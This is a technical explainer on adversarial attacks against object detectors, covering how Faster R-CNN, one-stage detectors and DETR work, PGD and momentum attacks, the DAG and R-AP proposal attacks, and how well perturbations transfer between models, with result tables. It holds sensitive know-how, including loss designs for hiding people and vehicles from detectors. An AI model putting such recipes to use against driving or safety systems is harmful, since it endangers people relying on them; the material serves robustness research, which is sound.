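# Feature-space and region-proposal attacks on object detectors, and how well they transfer

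## How object detectors work, and how attacks on them are built and measured

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and putting a labelled box around each one. Given a street photograph, a detector might list a car with a confidence of 0.97, a pedestrian with 0.91, and other guesses with confidences too low to act on, each with four box coordinates. An image classifier instead outputs one label for the whole picture, and a segmentation model marks which pixels belong to each object or category. Automated cars, surveillance systems and medical imaging software all use detectors.

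An attacker can make a detector fail by adding a small change, called a perturbation, to an image's pixels. The detector may then miss a car or report ten cars on an empty road. The attacker computes the perturbation on a source model, which they have a copy of. The perturbation transfers if it also works on a target model, which they don't have. Many papers call the source model the "surrogate" and the target model the "victim". Most attackers compute the perturbation from the source model's final output. Attackers who use feature-space and region-proposal attacks compute it from intermediate results inside the network, in the hope that two detectors are more alike internally than in their outputs.

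### From pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the two-stage detector used for experiments in much of this literature. Suppose its input is a 1,000 by 600 pixel street photograph with a car near the middle.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. The larger version of Faster R-CNN uses 13 layers of VGG-16, a network designed for classification. The backbone outputs a feature map, a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions spaced 16 image pixels apart, with 512 numbers at each position. Training determines what these numbers represent. Early layers generally respond to edges and textures, while later layers respond to parts of objects.

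At every grid position the detector places nine preset boxes, the anchors, in three sizes (areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels) and three shapes (square, wide and tall). That makes about 20,000 anchors for the whole image. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), slides over the feature map and outputs two things for each anchor: a score for whether it holds any object at all, and four offsets that move and stretch it towards that object. With x, y, w and h for the centre, width and height of the adjusted box, and the subscript a for the anchor, the offsets are

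$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a},\quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a},\quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},\quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

Suppose the car is centred at (500, 320) and measures 280 by 150 pixels. A wide anchor of the middle size, 362 by 181, is centred at (504, 312). The correct offsets are then about −0.01, 0.04, −0.26 and −0.19, which barely shift the anchor and modestly shrink its width and height. At this stage the RPN only separates objects from background and does not identify the object as a car.

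Dozens of neighbouring anchors end up on the same car, so the detector removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, which left about 2,000 boxes, and passed on the 300 with the highest scores as region proposals. Faster R-CNN takes its detection head from its predecessor, *Fast R-CNN* (2015). For each proposal, the head pools the matching part of the feature map and outputs class probabilities and a refined box. The detector then removes boxes below a confidence threshold and runs NMS again, separately for each class, to produce the final list.

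The RPN and the head both read the same feature map, so damage to that map affects both. The backbone that makes the map takes most of the computing time. With VGG-16, it took 141 of the 198 milliseconds that Ren and colleagues measured per image, compared with 10 for the proposals. The detector can tolerate some damage to the RPN alone. Ren and colleagues switched off parts of the RPN and measured mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, here out of 100. When they ignored the RPN's scores and drew 100 proposals at random, mAP fell from 55.1 to 44.6, but with 1,000 random proposals it fell only from 56.3 to 55.8. Removing the box offsets, at 300 proposals, lowered it from 56.8 to 52.1. These tests were not attacks, and an attacker can do more damage than random selection does by pushing the real objects to the bottom of the ranking.

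One-stage detectors such as SSD, YOLO and RetinaNet drop the proposal stage. They predict classes and boxes directly from the feature maps in a single pass, relative to anchors or grid cells, but still need NMS at the end. RetinaNet appears often in transfer experiments.

Detection transformers do away with that too. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) proposed DETR, in which a convolutional backbone still makes the feature map. An encoder then relates all the map's positions to one another through attention, which computes each output as a weighted mix of the inputs. A decoder takes in a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, so the model learns not to output duplicates. The original DETR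 uses the same queries for every image. Later two-stage variants, which *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) describes, build them from the top-ranked proposals for each image, which brings back something like an RPN.

### Computing a perturbation

The clean image is x, and the perturbed image is x′. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Budgets of 8 and 16 are common.

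The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness for classifiers. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\big)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, and J is the loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise J. The sign function keeps only plus or minus, so each pixel moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that is more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. If the attacker wants to lower J, the plus before α becomes a minus. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), a paper on attacking detection transformers, uses typical settings of ε = 8, α = 2 and ten steps. Without the projection,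 a pixel could move by as much as 20, well beyond the limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, so they treated it as close to the best that an attacker with gradients can do.

That concerns the model under attack. Transfer is another matter. A perturbation that PGD has fitted tightly to one network may be useless on the next, much as a student who memorises last year's exam may fail this year's. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this with MI-FGSM, which carries a running memory of earlier gradients:

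$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{t})}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{t}) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The vector g accumulates gradients from past steps and starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of g carries over to the next step; at μ = 0 the method reduces to the plain iterative attack, I-FGSM. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which keeps a step with a large gradient from outweighing the others. Setting α to ε divided by the number of steps keeps the image within the budget, so no projection is needed. Dong and colleagues argued that accumulating gradients stabilizes the update direction and moves the image past poor local maxima that exist only in the source model.

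Their results on ImageNet classifiers, with Inception v3 as the source model, show the size of the effect. The figures are the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. FGSM is the version of the attack that takes one large step.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

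Iterating the attack raised its success rate to 100% on the model it was built on, but made it transfer less well to other models. Adding momentum kept the 100% success rate and roughly doubled the transfer rate, without changing the loss.

### Where the loss sits

Both rules work for any J that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. The choice of J is what separates the families of attacks, and the anatomy of a two-stage detector offers three places to measure it:

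```
pixels              <-- the only thing the attacker changes
   | backbone
feature maps        <-- feature loss
   | RPN
region proposals    <-- proposal loss
   | detection head
classes and boxes   <-- output loss
```

An output loss is a function of the final predictions. In TOG, a family of attacks from Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, the untargeted version raises the detector's own training loss, the sum of its errors on object presence, box position and class. A proposal loss is a function of the RPN's scores and offsets; RAP, for instance, lowers the scores of true objects and drags their boxes away. (DAG, an early attack that relabels proposals, needs the RPN for its candidates but measures its loss on the classes.) A feature loss involves no boxes or labels. In its simplest form it is the distance between the feature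 maps F of the perturbed and the clean image:

$$J_{\text{feature}}(x') = \lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert_2^2$$

In every case, the gradient runs back through the network to the image, and the attacker changes pixels rather than editing the target's feature maps directly. An attack is called "feature-space" because its loss is computed on feature maps.

With the simple feature loss, the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so an attack that starts exactly there never moves. A random start fixes this, as does pulling the features towards another map, such as the random one UEA uses.

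Output losses are harder to use on a two-stage detector. Several proposals usually cover one object, and the attacker has to spoil the classification in all of them. NMS also makes a hard choice between keeping and deleting each box, which provides no useful gradient. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN mistook for other objects. To get around these problems, it ran the RPN once per step, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and averaged the classification loss over them. This worked well enough, but it ties the perturbation to the boxes that one particular RPN kept. A feature loss avoids these problems, and an attacker can compute it on a one-stage detector, a DETR or even a plain classifier, whereas a proposal loss only works on detectors that generate proposals.

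### White boxes, black boxes and three kinds of transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and can compute gradients on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers query the target many times and use its outputs to adjust the perturbation, while others don't query it and rely on transfer from a source model. Terms for intermediate cases vary. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack grey-box if the target differs from the source only in its backbone or training data, and black-box if the detection algorithm itself differs.

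How well a perturbation transfers depends on what differs between the source and target models. They may have different backbones, be different types of detector, or perform different tasks, such as detection and segmentation. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) measured all three cases with an output loss, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 on 1,000 driving images. When the source was Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the mAP of the same detector with a Swin-T backbone, which is a transformer, fell from 31.8 to 17.0. For models that shared the source's ResNet-50 backbone, mAP fell from 28.7 to 2.2 on RetinaNet and from 19.8 to 1.5 on Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model.

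So changing the backbone protected the target far better than changing the detector type or the task. The last figure calls for some caution because Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch for masks, so switching between them changes little of the network. The researchers had also fine-tuned every model on the same driving dataset, which probably helps transfer in every case.

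### Scoring the damage

A predicted box matches a real one if their intersection over union (IoU) is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both. If one were the real box and the other a prediction, they would match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

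To calculate average precision for one class, the scorer ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, computing at each point the precision (the share of detections so far that are right) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision summarises the resulting curve as the mean precision over a range of recall levels, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. Almost any kind of damage lowers mAP, including missed objects, false detections with high confidence, changed labels and shifted boxes, so a drop in mAP does not identify the kind of damage. Attack papers sometimes add narrower measures for that reason. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists the disappearance rate, which is the percentage of objects that the detector misses completely after the attack.

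mAP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, traditionally uses a threshold of 0.5, while COCO, which has 80 classes, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. In 2015 Ren and colleagues reported an mAP of 73.2 for Faster R-CNN on the VOC 2007 test set. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) trained a Faster R-CNN on the same combined VOC data, tested it on the same set with the COCO measure, and got 41.0. Their detector is surely no worse than the 2015 one, and its score is lower because the COCO measure is stricter. An attack that reduces mAP to 20 therefore means something different under each measure.

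A subtler trap concerns the clean score. Suppose attack A takes one detector from an mAP of 50 down to 20, and attack B takes another detector from 30 down to 15 (both invented). By remaining mAP, B looks stronger, since it leaves 15 against 20. But the share of mAP lost,

$$\frac{\text{clean mAP} - \text{attacked mAP}}{\text{clean mAP}}$$

is 60% for A and 50% for B, so by this measure A wins. B got its low figure largely by starting from a weaker detector.

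This also happened in the experiment of Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, where the perturbation from Faster R-CNN took a RetinaNet with a PVT backbone from 29.8 to 12.8, and the segmentation model Mask2Former from 21.0 to 9.4. Mask2Former ended with the lower score but lost a slightly smaller share of it, 55% against the RetinaNet's 57%. The gap is small here, so the sensible reading is that transfer was about equal, but it may be larger in other experiments. The two measures always agree on a single target with a single clean score, so the problem arises only in comparisons across targets, which transfer studies depend on. The share lost is usually the fairer figure for those comparisons, though it is biased too, because a weak detector may find only the big, obvious objects, which are probably the hardest to hide.

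### The shared-feature hypothesis

Most feature-space attacks assume that models with different outputs still have much in common in their early and middle features. A perturbation that disrupts these features should therefore transfer better than one that disrupts the source model's output.

There are decent reasons to expect attacks on a detector's features to transfer to other detectors. Detectors usually start from a pretrained backbone. Ren and colleagues initialised theirs from a network trained on ImageNet classification, and Carion and colleagues did the same for DETR. Chow and colleagues expected an attack on the backbone's feature map to work on any other detector with the same backbone. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms (2026)* similarly concludes from earlier black-box attacks that perturbations aimed at basic visual features, such as edges and textures,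 generalise better than those aimed at one model's decision boundary.

Another explanation for transfer, from Dong and colleagues, is that different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image. If that fully explained transfer, a loss on the model's output would already be the right objective for an attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists other possible explanations, including overlapping regions of adversarial inputs and a reliance on patterns that people cannot perceive. It also lists the flatness of the loss around the perturbed image, but notes that the evidence for this conflicts.

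To support the hypothesis, a feature loss has to transfer better than an output loss, which also damages features because it works through the backbone. The figures for RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN show how well an output loss alone can transfer when the backbone is the same. A feature loss may even do worse, because a loss that rewards any change to the feature map can use up the allowed perturbation on features that the detection head doesn't use. "Shared" features also have to mean that both networks depend on the same patterns in the image, since two networks generally don't keep the same pattern in the same channel.

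*Corrupting Attention* reports that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family, even though one of the models it tests has a ResNet-50 backbone, which many convolutional detectors also use. Sharing a backbone architecture therefore does not seem to be enough for good transfer. Long joint training with a transformer may change the backbone's features, or the attention layers may repair some of the damage. The poor transfer is consistent with either explanation.

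A clean test of a loss would change only the loss and keep the source model, budget, number of steps and update rule fixed. Few comparisons do this. Dong and colleagues raised transfer from 22.8% to 48.8% by adding momentum alone, so when a new attack combines a feature loss with a better optimiser, its advantage over plain PGD could come from either.

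## Attacking the labels and boxes of region proposals

Two early attacks target Faster R-CNN's region proposals. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG, 2017) makes the detection head give every proposal a wrong class. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP, 2018) acts one stage earlier, trying to stop the region proposal network (RPN) from making useful proposals. Both papers include transfer tables, which merit close reading because later work added less than one might expect. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, still described transfer attacks on detection and segmentation as little studied compared with attacks on classifiers.

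### Giving every proposal a wrong label

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced DAG in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They noticed that a detector classifies many proposals in one image, and a segmentation model classifies many pixels. An attacker can treat these proposals or pixels as a list of N targets and try to make the model misclassify all of them at once.

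In the earlier example of the street photograph with the car, the attacker runs the source detector on the clean image and collects its proposals. The attacker lists the proposals for which the IoU with a real object and the detector's confidence in that object's class are both above 0.1, and ignores those on background. Both thresholds are low, so the list includes many imprecise boxes around the car as well as the good ones.

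Every listed proposal tₙ has a true label lₙ and now needs a wrong one, l′ₙ. For each image the attacker draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its place. If "car" lands on "sofa", then "sofa" becomes the wrong label for every proposal on every car in the photograph. The loss sums over the whole list:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(x', t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x', t_n)\big]$$

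Here f_c(x′, tₙ) is the detection head's score for class c on proposal tₙ, before the softmax. Reducing L lowers the car score and raises the sofa score across all the proposals at once. L is an output loss in the previous section's terms.

At each step the attacker checks which proposals the detector still classifies correctly and computes the gradient from those alone. A proposal leaves this active set as soon as any wrong class has the top score, whether or not that class is "sofa", and returns if "car" has the top score again. The active set usually shrinks fast, which saves computation, and excluding the misclassified proposals keeps them from outweighing the remaining ones in the gradient.

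The attacker then scales the gradient and adds it to the image. With 𝒯ₘ for the active set at step m, the update is

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m}\big[\nabla_x f_{l'_n} - \nabla_x f_{l_n}\big], \qquad x^{m+1} = x^{m} + \frac{\gamma}{\lVert r_m\rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

The denominator is the largest absolute value in rₘ. With γ = 0.5, the most affected pixel value moves by half a grey level and the others move proportionally less, whereas PGD moves every pixel by the full step. The attack ends when the active set is empty, or after 150 steps for detectors and 200 for segmentation models. It took 47 steps on average against a Faster R-CNN with the small ZF backbone and 41 against one with VGG-16. It failed to converge on fewer than 1% of images.

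### Why the proposals have to be dense

Xie and colleagues found that DAG doesn't work well enough when it uses only the 300 or so proposals that the RPN normally passes on. The perturbation changes the image, so the RPN outputs a different set of boxes. The detector may classify these new boxes correctly, because DAG's loss only covers the original ones.

The fix was to make the proposals so dense that any new box would lie close to an old one. Raising the overlap threshold of non-maximum suppression (NMS) from 0.70 to 0.90 increased the average number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000.

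This helps because NMS at 0.90 keeps boxes that are closer together than NMS at 0.70 does. When two identical 100-pixel-wide boxes are offset sideways, their IoU falls to 0.90 at about 5 pixels and to 0.70 at about 18, so these are the smallest offsets each threshold allows. In the VGG-16 detector, one position on the feature map covers 16 image pixels. Two boxes 5 pixels apart therefore pool almost the same numbers from that map, and a perturbation that spoils one will probably spoil the other. This is much less certain for boxes 18 pixels apart.

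Xie and colleagues tested this with perturbations from the ZF detector. As they raised the threshold, mAP under attack fell on both the source detector and a second ZF detector trained on more data. The attack also converged more slowly because it had more proposals to attack.

### What carried over from DAG

DAG works very well on the source model, but it transfers less well to other models. It lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. In the table below, "07" stands for the VOC 2007 training images and "0712" for the combined 2007 and 2012 training images. R-FCN, another two-stage detector, used a ResNet-101 backbone and served only as a target.

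| Perturbation from | ZF, 07 | ZF, 0712 | VGG, 07 | VGG, 0712 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZF, 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| VGG, 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| Sum of the two | 3.98 | 21.63 | 7.00 | 44.14 | 71.56 |
| Same sum, shuffled | 58.30 | 61.08 | 68.63 | 71.82 | 77.71 |

The attack keeps much of its effect when the training data changes. The ZF perturbation takes the other ZF detector from 61.07 to 22.15. Overlap between the two training sets might explain this, but a ZF detector that Xie and colleagues trained on entirely separate images still fell from 56.03 to 25.40.

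Changing the backbone removes most of the attack's effect. The perturbation that severely degrades the ZF detector lowers the VGG detector's score only from 69.14 to 66.01, although both are Faster R-CNNs with the same kind of RPN and head, trained on the same images.

DAG perturbations also transferred between tasks when the two models shared a backbone. Xie and colleagues generated a perturbation on an FCN segmentation model with a VGG backbone and added it to the input of the VGG detector. On a set of 687 images, the detector's score fell from 68.88 to 56.33. The perturbation from the ZF detector lowered it only to 66.63 on the same images, so a segmentation model with the same backbone was a much better source than a detector with a different one. The perturbation from the VGG detector also lowered the FCN's mean IoU, the usual segmentation score, from 54.87 to 43.06.

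The segmentation results include an even cleaner comparison, in which the source and task are fixed and the main difference is the target's backbone. The FCN's perturbation lowered the score of DeepLab, another segmentation model, from 70.72 to 45.16 when DeepLab had a VGG backbone, but only from 76.11 to 73.98 when it had a ResNet-101 backbone.

These results, which came from an output loss, fit the shared-feature hypothesis quite well, but they don't establish what the VGG models share. Such models usually start from the same public ImageNet weights, so either the architecture or the shared starting weights could explain the transfer.

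The shuffled perturbations are a sensible control because randomly permuting a perturbation's rows and columns keeps all its values but destroys the pattern. Xie and colleagues averaged results over three shuffles. The VGG detector scored 68.68 with its own perturbation shuffled, compared with 5.92 with it intact. In the table above, the shuffled sum lowers R-FCN's score by 0.35 points, while the intact sum lowers it by 6.50. The small transfer effects therefore don't come from noise in general.

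DAG's weak transfer may be partly due to its small perturbations. DAG has no perturbation budget and stops once the source model gets every listed proposal wrong, by which point it has changed the image very little. Converted to the 0 to 255 scale, the perturbation sizes that Xie and colleagues report for detectors correspond to a root mean square change of about 0.2 to 0.4 per colour value. A perturbation that used a full budget of 8 at every pixel would be at least 20 times larger.

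The 2026 measurements are consistent with this. With a budget of 16, Chen and colleagues did far more damage across backbones than DAG did. Even then, attacks barely transferred between some pairs of models. When they optimised images against the segmentation model Mask2Former, a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's detections on those images stayed close to the true objects in number and size.

DAG transferred poorly in later tests. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) computed perturbations on YOLOv8x, a one-stage detector, and used them against detectors with other backbones, including Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. DAG succeeded 16.23% of the time, compared with 73.61% to 84.37% for the paper's own method. The comparison may be unfair to DAG, because the paper proposes a rival attack and YOLOv8x has no RPN to supply the dense proposals that DAG was designed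 around. Still, the gap is wide enough that DAG is probably the worse transfer attack.

### Adding perturbations together

If a perturbation works on one backbone but barely affects another, an attacker with several source models can compute a perturbation on each and add them together. Xie and colleagues added the ZF and VGG perturbations, and the sum disabled both source detectors almost as thoroughly as the separate perturbations had, leaving them at 3.98 and 7.00.

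Their explanation is that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations. They mean this functionally: adding the perturbation r_A from network A to an image hardly changes the output of network B,

$$f^{B}(x + r_A) \approx f^{B}(x)$$

so each part of the sum does its own job and stays out of the other's way.

The perturbations also seem to be nearly perpendicular geometrically, judging by the sizes reported in the paper. Xie and colleagues summed four perturbations, from two detectors and two segmentation models, with separate sizes of roughly 0.35, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.43 grey levels. Their sum would measure 1.4 if all four pointed the same way and 0.7 if they were perpendicular, and the reported size comes to about 0.6. This is unsurprising because an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

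Orthogonality explains why one image can fool all the source models, but not why the sum also hurts a model that contributed nothing to it. R-FCN lost 2.19 points to the ZF perturbation, 3.27 to the VGG one and 6.50 to both together. If each perturbation had no effect on other architectures, the last figure would be close to zero. The combined loss must come from small leftover effects that accumulate, in this case to slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. The effects are only roughly additive, though. On another set of 110 images, the four-way sum took R-FCN from 80.20 to 64.52, a loss of 15.68 points, while the four separate losses total 19.35.

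The summed perturbations are also larger than the individual ones because they were not rescaled. Enlarging a single perturbation by the same amount would presumably have produced some of the improvement.

### Attacking the RPN itself

*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) criticized DAG for depending on the final predictions of one particular model. It proposed R-AP, which instead attacks the region proposal network (RPN), a component of most detectors and instance segmentation models at the time. If the RPN outputs no good boxes, the later stages should fail too. *Corrupting Attention* groups DAG and R-AP as attacks on proposals, anchors or objectness scores, but of the two, only R-AP has a loss that uses the RPN's own outputs.

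R-AP's loss includes only positive proposals. Proposal j is positive (zⱼ = 1) if its IoU with some real object is above 0.1 and its RPN score sⱼ is above 0.4. All other proposals have zⱼ = 0.

The loss has two terms. The label loss lowers the scores of the m proposals wherever they are positive, so that the RPN takes objects for background:

$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \log s_j$$

The shape loss pulls each of the RPN's four predicted offsets towards a preset value τ:

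$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\big[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\big]$$

Even if the RPN still detects an object, its box should then be wrong. Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000 for all four offsets.

Each step computes the gradient of the sum of the two terms, rescales it to a Euclidean length of 30, subtracts it from the image and clips the pixels to the valid range. The attack stops after 210 steps, when no positive proposals remain, or when the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 decibels. A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a root mean square change of about 8 grey levels.

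Every run went the full 210 steps and stayed above 30 decibels, so the quality limit can hardly have mattered. Even if all 210 steps, each of length 30, went in the same direction, they would change a 640 by 480 colour image by 6.6 grey levels per colour value. This maximum is far more than DAG's 0.2 to 0.4, so comparing the two attacks' transfer figures directly is risky.

### What a shape target of 100,000 does

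Li and colleagues present the shape loss as an addition to the label loss. But a short calculation from their published settings implies that the shape loss accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. This is an inference, not a result they report.

Let uⱼ be the raw score that a sigmoid turns into sⱼ. For a positive proposal, the gradients of the two terms with respect to the RPN's raw outputs are

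$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial u_j} = 1 - s_j < 0.6, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{shape}}}{\partial \Delta x_j} = 2(\Delta x_j - 100{,}000) \approx -200{,}000$$

The bound of 0.6 on the label gradient holds because sⱼ is above 0.4, and the gradient is close to zero for a confident proposal. Real offsets are small, such as −0.26 for the width of the car's anchor, so they barely change the shape gradient. The shape gradient for each of the four offsets is therefore over 300,000 times the label gradient.

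Both gradients still have to pass back through the network to reach the pixels. They share nearly the whole route, because the scores and offsets come from two parallel output layers that take the same hidden features as input. The label term would matter only if the score were about 100,000 times more sensitive to pixel changes than the offsets are, and nothing in the design suggests such a difference.

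The rescaling weakens the label term further because it shrinks the combined gradient to a length of 30 units, whatever its original size. If the two outputs respond about equally to the pixels, the label term contributes roughly 0.0001 of those 30 units per step. Over 210 steps this adds up to around 0.02 units, spread over about 900,000 pixel values.

No box gets near the target offset of 100,000, and the slope of the loss is practically constant over the range that boxes do reach. The loss therefore pushes all four offsets upwards, which moves boxes right and down and makes them bigger. The car's anchor is 362 pixels wide, so raising the horizontal offset by 0.5 moves the box 181 pixels to the right. If the box had fitted the car perfectly before, its IoU with the car is now 0.21, which is too low for a useful detection but still above the 0.1 that makes a proposal positive.

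That may be why no run exhausted its positive proposals. A strong label loss would have pushed scores below 0.4 and emptied the set, at least on easy images. One published example is also consistent with this explanation, since the detector still classifies the object correctly but draws a badly distorted box around it.

The conclusion would not hold if the code that Li and colleagues ran weighted the two terms differently from the paper. Testing each term alone would show whether it holds, but their 2018 experiments only used the two together. *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, replaced the fixed target with a bounded loss.

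### How far the RPN attack carries

Li and colleagues computed perturbations on the RPNs of five Faster R-CNNs and tested each one on all five detectors and on R-FCN. They used 3,000 COCO images and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Perturbation from | VGG-16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
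| Gaussian noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
| Half the sum of all five | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

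On the diagonal, where the source and target are the same, attacking the RPN is enough to break the detector. The VGG-16 model's mAP falls from 59.2 to 5.1, even though the loss doesn't involve its detection head or any object classes. The damage is much smaller off the diagonal. The VGG-16 perturbation lowers the ResNet-50 detector's mAP by about a fifth, and the MobileNet perturbation lowers every other detector's mAP by less than 3 points.

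Attacks don't transfer well among the three ResNets, even though the models are deeper and shallower versions of the same design. Against ResNet-101, ResNet-50 is no better a source than VGG-16, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. Being from the same family doesn't seem to be enough for transfer, whatever the reason DAG transferred between models with the same VGG backbone.

R-FCN is the only detector here that was not used to generate perturbations. Its score falls from 60.1 to 52.0 under perturbations from ResNet-101, the most effective single source. R-FCN commonly uses a ResNet-101 backbone, so a shared backbone may partly explain even this modest drop.

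Adding all five perturbations and halving the result lowers R-FCN to 47.0. This is better evidence for combining sources than DAG's sums, because halving limits the size of the perturbation. The halved sum of five perpendicular perturbations of equal length is only about 12% longer than one of them. However, the combined perturbation is less effective on the source models. It leaves the VGG-16 detector at 37.5, far above the 5.1 from that detector's own perturbation at full strength.

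Results are similar on instance segmentation, which finds objects and outlines each one. Mask R-CNN's score fell from 60.3 to 51.0 under the best single source and to 43.6 under the combination. The score of FCIS, an older model, fell from 61.0 to 50.8 and 45.9. Both models contain an RPN, so the attacks transferred to another task but still to the same kind of component.

### The RPN loss in other attacks

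Later attackers mostly used an RPN loss as one ingredient among several. The Universal Physical Camouflage attack of Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, designs patterns for clothes and cars that hide the wearer or the vehicle from a detector. Its RPN loss averages over the proposals:

$$L_{\text{rpn}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(s_i, y) + s_i\,\lVert d_i - \Delta d\rVert_1\big]$$

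The first term pulls each score sᵢ towards y, the score for background. The second pulls the box coordinates dᵢ towards a preset wrong value Δd, and its factor sᵢ gives more weight to the boxes that the RPN is most confident about. Because the distance is a sum of absolute values, its gradient with respect to the box doesn't grow with the distance to the target. A distant target therefore can't make the second term far outweigh the first, the way it does in R-AP.

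The attack begins with this loss alone, for up to 100 iterations. When the number of good proposals has dropped, it adds losses on the head's classes and boxes. Huang and colleagues measured how often Faster R-CNN still found a standing person in rendered scenes. With a VGG-16 backbone, the joint attack lowered the rate from 0.98 to 0.07, compared with 0.18 for a pattern built from the class loss alone. With ResNet-101, the rate was 0.11 under the joint attack and 0.30 under the class loss alone. The joint attack is stronger, but it also adds a loss on the final boxes, so the whole gain can't be attributed to attacking the RPN.

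The attack transfers much better from ResNet-101 to VGG-16 than the other way. The VGG-16 pattern, tested on walking people, only took a ResNet-101 detector from 0.99 to 0.78, while the ResNet-101 pattern took a VGG-16 detector from 0.95 to 0.10. The patterns are large and visible, so these results are weak evidence of how small perturbations would transfer. No test isolates the effect of the RPN loss on transfer.

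*G-UAP* (2019) kept the perturbation digital and made it universal, so that one fixed pattern added to any image leads the RPN to classify objects as background. The attacker doesn't need to choose a wrong label for each proposal or know how many objects there are.

### Why breaking the proposals works, and why it stays local

The detection head processes only the regions that the RPN proposes. If no proposal covers a car, the head never pools the car's features and cannot detect it. The head can correct a box that is slightly off, but not one that has shifted by half a car's length and doubled in size. The RPN is therefore a single point of failure in a two-stage detector, but an attacker must suppress or displace nearly all the boxes around an object, because a few good ones are enough for the head to detect it.

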